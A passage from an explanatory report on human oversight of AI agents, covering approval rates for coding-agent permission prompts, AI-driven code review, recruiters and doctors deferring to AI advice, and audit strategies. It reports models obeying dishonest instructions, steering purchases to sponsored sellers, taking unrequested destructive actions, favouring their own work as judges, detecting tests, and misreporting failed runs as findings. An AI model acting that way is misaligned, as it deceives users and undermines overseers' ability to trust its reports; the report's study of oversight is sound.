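| 42% | Strong | 71% | 17.2 | 41.0 |

If the buyer could insist on the strong model, she would pay a 30% share and keep 44.1. But at 30% the seller earns more from the cheap model, so he uses it and the buyer keeps only 36.4. She has to raise the share to about 42% before the seller prefers the strong model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their equations to real models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simulated buyers and sellers that learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted contracts.

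Paying for accuracy requires somebody to measure it. A mathematics problem has an answer key, but a lawyer who signs an AI-written brief unread does not know how good it is, so she cannot pay according to its quality. Feng and Stiller (2026) found in *Who Pays for Thinking?* that charging by use can lead sellers to generate too much, while a fixed price per task can lead them to hold back computation that would have been worth its cost. Law firms' clients face much the same choice between hourly bills and fixed fees.

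A seller may also have reasons to steer the answer. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping system that finds the same item for $425 at one shop and $450 at another, and buys it from the second because the system's maker has a deal with that shop. A human agent who did this would break his duty of loyalty, and the customer might never learn about the cheaper offer. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A coding agent might similarly favour its maker's paid services, and a reviewer who checked only whether the code worked would miss it.

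### When people give machines dishonest instructions

The person who delegates can also cause the problem. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, described in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the first main study, 597 people each rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Some reported their own rolls, while others gave instructions to a machine that reported for them. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar.

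| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By telling the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they did not have to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine decided how to make it, much as people in the earlier experiments let another person make the selfish choice. But honesty also fell among those who had to write down every false report, which surprised the researchers.

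In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more. The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and about 60% in a second game, where people could hide earnings from a tax that went to the Red Cross.

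When the researchers swapped the instructions, machines still followed those meant for humans, and many humans still refused those meant for machines, so the wording of the requests does not fully explain the human agents' refusals. Of the warnings given to the models, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions helped most, and a general reminder about fairness helped less.

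The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not apply to current systems. The results on how people give instructions will probably hold for longer, because they depend less on the model than on how much a person has to spell out.

In professional work, a subordinate's conscience can be a check on a supervisor. If a partner tells an associate to backdate a document, the associate may refuse or tell a colleague. If she asks an AI drafting assistant instead and it complies, nobody else in the office has to know that she asked. She can also avoid asking for anything improper by telling the assistant to make the client's record look as strong as possible, and then sign the result without reading it.

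## How carefully do people review the work of AI systems?

The best measurements come from programming, because the software records what people approve. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. A busy user may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of the approvals by default, and it defended the change with data on how users had responded to the prompts.

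According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. As with the Utah judges, the approval rate alone does not show that anyone was careless, because most commands are harmless. When Anthropic tried an early version of the automated check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The comparison is rough because many of those actions would never have triggered a prompt. Still, a reviewer with excellent judgement might well approve more than 97%.

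### A dangerous command among harmless ones

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic planted an error. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.)

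Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check let through. They therefore caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that testers and the check had trouble with the same commands.

The 89% means little without a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The early version's false alarm rate was reassuringly low, at 0.4%. But that version also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' real sessions. Anthropic wrote at the time that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

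The 13.6% is the audit probability multiplied by the detection rate. If testers recognised the danger in 90% of the prompts they read, they read about 15% of all the prompts. If they recognised it in half, they read about 27%. Testers probably both skipped prompts and missed the danger in some they read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault, and they felt confident while missing defects that gave no visible sign.

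Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People tire, and they miss more faults when faults are rare. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more prompts and Anthropic does not say whether it timed the swap at random. Fatigue cannot be the main reason the overall figure is low, because five out of six testers missed the command even early on.

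It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone whose files were at risk. But they also knew that someone was judging their work. Many ordinary users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This can be sensible if the agent cannot reach anything valuable, but it does not suggest that people are keen to review each command.

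Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to have their data analysed. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

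This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and anyone who follows that advice will use manual approval where an agent can do the most damage. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions when the automated check is on, the share with serious harm will fall even if the agent does just as much damage.

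The company was also justifying a product change. It told customers that its business users with the automated check produced about 25% more code changes than those without it. It also chose the commands in the experiment and may have included kinds that its check handles well, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, the choice of commands would not easily explain why so few testers refused something clearly dangerous.

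### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of those, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. A plan describes in plain language what the agent intends to do, so a user can compare it with what she wants. Rejecting it may save her hours of work in the wrong direction. A permission prompt usually concerns one small step towards something she has already requested, and most of the time she gains nothing by refusing.

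This fits both Aghion and Tirole's account of when supervisors check and people's descriptions of their own behavior. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI systems said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some had deliberately paid less attention, while others noticed only afterwards that they had, including one who said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

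The gap does not prove that people review plans well. A user may reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, yet still miss a dangerous step in it. Plans may also be unsuitable more often than commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsuitable, someone who reviewed both equally carefully would produce these figures. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than those who don't. Anthropic planted a dangerous command but not a dangerous plan, so there is no detection rate for plans to compare with the 13.6%.

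### When the number of code changes doubles

Programmers also review finished work. One developer proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers this process at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, with data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

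| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

*The shares are approximate.*

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. With more people reviewing, the number of pull requests that received a comment rose by roughly two-thirds, but they made up a much smaller share of all pull requests. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

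The company deliberately caused part of the fall in human review when, late in the period, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The fall therefore does not mean that individual reviewers were ignoring what they had been asked to read. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to final acceptance.

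Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests in AI projects from 224 organisations had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Both studies suggest that reviewers struggle more with the amount of AI-written code than with the fact that AI wrote it.

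The company's code did not obviously get worse. Programmers can revert, or undo, a change that turns out to be a mistake. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and developers who started using AI did not revert a larger share of their work.

But a steady reversion rate does not show that quality has not fallen, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change. If people read a smaller share of the code, faults may stay hidden for longer. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better in any comparison with the rest. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than the 1.8-fold rise in pull requests overall, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults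 or new ones.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. If that is right, the AI reviewers may have successfully replaced the missing human reviewers, or the human reviewers may never have caught many serious faults. We cannot tell which from reversion rates.

### Does better advice make reviewers less careful?

If a supervisor checks less when an agent is more reliable, a better AI system could in theory lead to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter can either accept a system's verdict on a candidate or investigate for herself. Investigating always gives the right answer, but it takes enough effort that she does it only when it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the system is right 75% of the time, investigating adds 25 points, so she always investigates and makes no mistakes. If the system is right 85% of the time, investigating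 adds only 15 points, so she accepts every verdict and is wrong 15% of the time.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua made a more general version of this argument and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged whether 44 job applicants had mathematical ability above a certain level, with the first twelve applications for practice. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told those with AI how good their system was. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

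| Help from AI | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

*Estimates for the 32 applications after practice, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.*

Recruiters with the 85% system spent about eleven seconds less on each application than those with the 75% system, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The clearest effect was therefore that the weaker system slowed people down. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how many times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, and this did not differ reliably between the 85% and 75% groups.

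The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker system did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that better advice leads to worse decisions, though it is fairly good evidence that people adjust their effort to the quality of the advice they expect.

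The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thought the differences in time and effort were more likely to. He pointed out that the instructions differed in several ways at once, describing one system as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other as having performed "well" with "some". He wanted someone to repeat the experiment with different combinations of these words to find out what people were reacting to.

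Collins also noticed that the better system would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters lowered that to 74% by overruling it. Unlike the recruiter in the example, real recruiters could not find the right answer just by trying harder, since they were right only 72% of the time without help. Checking more carefully improves a decision only if the person checking can tell when the system is wrong.

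### Wrong advice and invented details in medicine

Doctors, too, sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4, an older model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In other experiments, doctors accepted bad advice even when they had the evidence to reject it.

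*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

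The radiologists had the X-rays, so they could have reached the right answer without help. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and three in ten of the later ones were wrong, which would be a very high error rate for a product in use. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious, while rarer errors could be easier to miss.

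*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another simulated diagnosis study, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when working without AI. The review also notes that people defer to a system more often when its output is harder to verify.

Doctors seem to do better when they review a draft note about a patient they have just seen, perhaps because they already know most of the facts they need to check. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a test in which six doctors used AI drafts to write discharge notes. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single error is very little evidence, but these doctors did much better than Anthropic's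 testers.

*For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from recorded speech, cites research that found a larger effect. Human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be harder to catch than invented details, because the reviewer has to remember something that is not on the page. In simulations, the software drafted the note for a 15-minute consultation in about a minute, and clinicians then took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

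### Two judges and their unread drafts

Sometimes nobody reviews an AI system's work before it reaches the public. This happened to two American federal judges in the summer of 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, issued a ruling on June 30 in a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him with a list of errors, which Senator Charles Grassley repeated in a letter to the judge. According to Grassley (2025), the ruling attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals withdrew the ruling the day after the lawyers wrote.

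On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary order in a case that a teachers' union had brought against state officials and that an appeals court later took away from him. Grassley's (2025) letter to Wingate noted that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, made factual statements that the record did not support, and relied on sworn statements from four people who appeared nowhere in the case. The defendants asked for a correction, and a new order replaced the first on July 23.

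In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and Wingate (2025) that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that their drafts normally go through several rounds of review, including citation checks, but that their chambers had released an early draft by mistake. If so, the audit probability for these two drafts was zero, and we can't tell from the errors how well the usual reviewers would have done. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings, and neither judge explained in his letter how an unreviewed draft came to be signed.

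Neals replaced his spoken ban on AI for legal research and drafting with a written one and strengthened his review process. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology. The ban's more basic weakness is that it relies on the drafter to follow it. The intern had already broken both the judge's rule and the law school's, so a written rule will help only if someone also checks the work.

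Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff to attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final version. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, and a missing printout makes a skipped step easy to see. But printed cases would not have exposed the wrong parties or the four missing witnesses in his own order. The second clerk could catch those errors only by comparing the draft with the case file.

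## What makes limited review more effective?

Judge Wingate's two remedies are printed cases, which take little time to check, and review by a second clerk, which takes many more hours. Most supervisors cannot get those hours, so they have to make better use of the time they have.

### Ten hours for 200 pieces of work

Suppose a partner has ten hours to review 200 short memos by her associates. She can spend three minutes on each, or she can read 30 of them in full and look up their sources, at 20 minutes per memo. She could choose those 30 at random or pick the ones that look riskiest.

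Assume that 12 memos contain a visible slip, such as a wrong date, which costs $500 if she misses it. Eight others contain a hidden shortcut, such as a case that nobody looked up, which costs $5,000 if she misses it. She finds half of the slips and 2% of the shortcuts in a three-minute look, and 90% of the slips and 80% of the shortcuts in a full reading. Assume also that she can partly predict which memos have faults, so the 30 she considers riskiest contain half of the faults of each kind.

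| How she spends the ten hours | Slips caught (of 12) | Shortcuts caught (of 8) | Loss prevented | Chance of catching any one shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every memo | 6.0 | 0.2 | $3,800 | 2% |
| Full reading of 30 drawn by lot | 1.6 | 1.0 | $5,610 | 12% |
| Full reading of the 30 riskiest | 5.4 | 3.2 | $18,700 | 80% in those 30, none in the rest |

*Averages, before the associates change their behaviour.*

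Reading the riskiest memos catches by far the most harm, but the associates may react to how she chooses which memos to read. With the stakes from the inspection game, a more than 10% chance of being caught deters an associate, and the lottery gives him a 12% chance. If the shortcuts are deliberate and he believes she will keep to the lottery, he stops taking them. The expected loss then falls from $46,000 with no review to about $5,200.

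If she reads the riskiest memos and the associates can tell which those are, they will do those 30 properly and run no risk of being caught taking shortcuts in the other 170. The loss is then about $23,300, even if they take no more shortcuts in the other memos than before. The three-minute look doesn't deter shortcuts and leaves a loss of about $42,200.

The best method therefore depends on why the faults occur. Random checks don't deter honest mistakes, and they don't deter a coding agent, which has nothing to lose. In those cases the partner should read whatever looks riskiest. With human associates, she can combine the two methods. If she reads the five riskiest memos and 25 drawn at random from the rest, an associate still faces a chance of just over 10% that any given memo will be read.

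These results are sensitive to the 2%. If a three-minute look found more than 12% of the shortcuts, it would deter them better than the lottery does.

She can also use a random sample to estimate how common faults are in the whole pile, which she can't do from the riskiest memos alone. She should record what she finds before anyone corrects it. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) describes an agent that is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer who corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. Anyone who judges the agent by the finished work will overrate it, a problem Azevedo calls masking, and may then cut the review that was catching its errors.

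### Planted errors as a remedy

An institution can plant errors to keep reviewers careful as well as to test them. The law firm could add faulty memos to the partner's pile and charge her $1,000 for each one she misses. A full reading costs her $50 and finds 80% of them, so reading every memo is worth her while once about 6% of the pile is planted (0.0625 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $50). Planted errors make her reading worthwhile, as honest errors did in the inspection game, and the firm can set their number, though it would also have to give her the extra hours to read.

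Planted errors may also counter the tendency to miss rare faults. In a 2007 paper, Wolfe and colleagues gave people who were searching images for targets short retraining periods, in which targets were common and feedback after each image told them whether they had been right. The participants then missed fewer targets, even when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study, by contrast, got no such feedback on the cancers added to their normal work. A few planted errors may therefore measure reviewers' attention without improving it if nobody mentions the errors afterwards.

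The measurements are also rough unless there are many tests. If a supervisor catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A larger problem is that she may learn to look for the kinds of error the firm usually plants. If the planted errors are all invented cases, she has no more reason than before to check whether a real case supports the argument, and she may spend less time checking.

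### Approving the plan and limiting the steps

Another remedy is to review the plan before work starts. A supervisor can read a one-page plan in a few minutes and reject it without wasting much effort. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which suggests they had opinions about the plans.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from a single plan to standing rules. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would save no time if she approved each reply, and she would miss a breach of confidence if she looked only at monthly totals. So she states beforehand what the secretary may do, which values it should respect and when it must ask her. Afterwards she reads its records and revises the rules.

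This can fail in several ways. She may forget to mention unpublished results, or the system may interpret her rule more narrowly than she meant. It may also break a rule it has interpreted correctly, and she may not notice when she reads the records. With plan review, too, the agent may depart from what the supervisor approved. Plan review saves her time only if she checks some of the finished work against the plan.

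Limits on what an agent can do without approval depend less on its good behaviour. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend stricter control of actions that nobody can undo. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it or deleting a database is not. If only 20 of an agent's 200 actions are irreversible, a supervisor who reviews only those can spend half an hour on each within her ten hours.

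Some software teams already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who let Claude Code run with its automated check but block the most dangerous deletion commands outright. A manager at Garner Health stopped Claude Code from sending messages to other people without approval. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each step by hand when he works on live systems, because he weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be". These are customer stories on Anthropic's own website, so they are better evidence of how people set limits than of how much harm the limits prevent.

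A limit covers only what somebody thought to forbid. A coding agent that cannot delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with an empty one. Tight limits also produce more requests for approval, and the supervisor may approve those without reading them too.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

A supervisor can also wait for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a reply to critics who thought the U.S. Congress neglected its oversight of government agencies, compares two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to object, and steps in when they do.

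McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer "fire alarms", in which they respond to complaints, to "police patrols", in which they inspect a sample of conduct themselves. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that has harmed nobody, and it still misses violations outside the sample. An alarm directs attention to conduct that somebody objects to, and the people who raise it do most of the work. McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms would usually serve Congress's aims better too, because laws are often too vague for a patrol to identify violations until someone complains.

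The alarm worked in the Kansas case because Overstock's lawyers had the brief, a reason to attack it and the skill to look up its cases. The people whose homes the Utah police searched were much worse placed to raise one. Complaints work for faults that a capable person will notice before the harm is permanent and will have some reason to report. A borrower can see that her bank has the wrong balance for her account, but a job applicant has no way of knowing that a recruiter's software misread her CV.

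If complaints about one associate stop, the partner therefore can't easily tell whether he has improved or his clients have given up. She could spend part of her ten hours on complaints and use the lottery for work where the victims of a mistake are unlikely to notice it. She should also remember that in the Indonesian villages Olken studied, involving the villagers seems to have helped only where nobody expected a professional audit.

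### Work that is cheaper to check than to do

In the ten-hour example, the three-minute look did badly because a shortcut doesn't show on the page. Suppose the partner requires associates to link each citation to the exact passage it relies on, which takes them a little more work. An invented case has no passage to link to, so a quick look might find 60% of the shortcuts instead of 2%. She would then catch nearly five of the eight in the same ten hours, making the quick look the best method instead of the worst. No associate facing the earlier stakes would risk a shortcut.

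Links show that a source exists and contains certain words, but the partner still has to decide whether those words support the argument. Links also won't show her a contrary case that the associate left out.

Tests do something similar for software. The programmer states what the program should do in particular cases, and a computer checks whether it does. Stating general rules that must always hold also helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in older versions of four programs. Each bug broke a rule that the program should obey. The model's code review found 11 bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers told it the rule. When the model instead tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found eight bugs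 without being told the rule and all 21 when told.

The hint was unusually helpful, because the researchers already knew which rule each program broke. A supervisor has to list the important rules without knowing where the fault is. Still, spending an hour writing down what must always be true may be more useful than spending it reading code.

A machine-checked proof covers every case within its stated conditions. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program-verification company, announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned existing tests into exact mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where data enters a library, would not cause a crash under certain conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to read the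 code line by line.

Claude found faults that ordinary testing had missed for years, repaired them and proved the repaired versions safe. One fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. People have long been able to write such proofs, but slowly. Anthropic's announcement gave the example of seL4, a small operating system core whose verification took 20 person-years.

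Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make such proofs common. He argued that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so the supervisor can trust it without trusting the model. He thought the hard part would become stating the right property.

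The main gap in a proof is that it doesn't check whether its stated properties cover everything the program should do. An image decoder that turned every photograph black could still be proved never to crash. Anthropic's guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into each proof, and for now they apply to simple programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated version of Linux.

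The running program may also differ from the one in the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves which AI model produced a reply. The system is set out in a published paper, a formal version in the proof language Lean, and the code that people run. The team does not promise that these match, so somebody has to review the formal statements by hand.

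Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations that work on Lean reviewed the code independently and were confident in it. In WGCU's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that the computer was far pickier than he was, but that he did not yet understand why the result was true. A supervisor who only needs to know that a result holds can stop when the checker accepts it, but one who has to explain the result or build on it still has to read the proof.

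### Automated reviewers

Much professional work has no exact property to prove, but an AI system can do the reading instead, reviewing all 200 memos in full and the last as carefully as the first. These systems are improving quickly. In the bug experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs without hints, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of the improvement, since the later models recalled most of the bugs that had been public since 2024 or earlier. But Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall, and Sonnet 4.5 found none of those.

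An automated reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews, especially if both are copies of one model. Adding a different reviewer helps more than adding another copy. If one reviewer misses 20% of faults and a second independently misses 20%, only 4% would get past both. If the second were instead a copy that missed three-quarters of the faults the first missed, 15% would get past both.

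Models also tend to favour their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. If a law firm had one model draft memos and then choose between those drafts and an associate's, the model would probably reject some of the associate's drafts that were better than its own.

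Sometimes the reviewer cannot do what the check requires. The Remote Labor Index measures how many paid freelance projects AI agents complete to a professional standard. When its researchers tried replacing the human judges with AI, the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaw, and AI agents did this badly.

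The AI judges did rank the models in the right order. If they can also rank individual pieces of work, which is harder, a supervisor could use one to pick the 30 riskiest memos without trusting its verdict on any of them.

Review also works better when the reviewer runs the code and data instead of only reading about them. In an experiment in which 936 AI agents carried out research, reviewers who saw only a paper's text overlooked errors in its code, and running the code and data revealed flaws they had missed (described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of an error that readers can miss when the text is plausible. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It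 then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Someone therefore has to check the automated reviewer, and planted errors work well for this. A company can run a thousand of them through the reviewer overnight and estimate its detection rate to within about three percentage points, without making anyone feel distrusted. But Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when they are being tested, so the results may overstate how many errors the reviewer catches in ordinary work. A person should also read a random sample of the work it has passed, because reading only what it flags would reveal its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

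### How many AI agents can one person oversee?

A manager's span of control is the number of people she can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to find the equivalent for AI agents, the number an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They give no figure, because it depends on how complex the work is, how serious a mistake would be and how reliable the agents are.

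Azevedo's formula for review capacity makes an estimate possible. Suppose a share σ of an agent's work is right before review, the reviewer corrects a share c of the errors in whatever she reads, and a share p of the finished work must be right. She then has to read at least this share of it:

(p − σ) / ((1 − σ)c).

In Azevedo's example, p is 80%, σ is 55% and c is 65%, so the supervisor must read 85% of the work. If she can read 30 pieces properly in ten hours, she could handle about 35 in that time, enough to oversee three agents producing ten pieces each. If the agents were right 75% of the time, she would need to read only 31% of their work and could oversee nine. If they were right 80% of the time, she would not need to review any of their work under the formula.

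These numbers offer little reassurance. The formula measures average quality and doesn't account for one disastrous error among many good results. It also assumes that she corrects the same share of errors no matter how many agents she has, but Anthropic's testers became worse at spotting danger as they went through more prompts.

In practice, people choose how many agents to run without any such calculation. OpenAI found that two-thirds of its researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In October 2026 each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an extreme case. One engineer asked Claude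 Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. Nobody could have followed their steps, but the engineer could see whether the finished system started up on a laptop. For work like this, the number of agents one person can supervise depends mostly on how good the final tests are.

### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that help to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assist courts. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and ignore, overrule or stop it. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone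 remotely from their face or other features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to make sure their overseers are competent, a duty the amendment left in place, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

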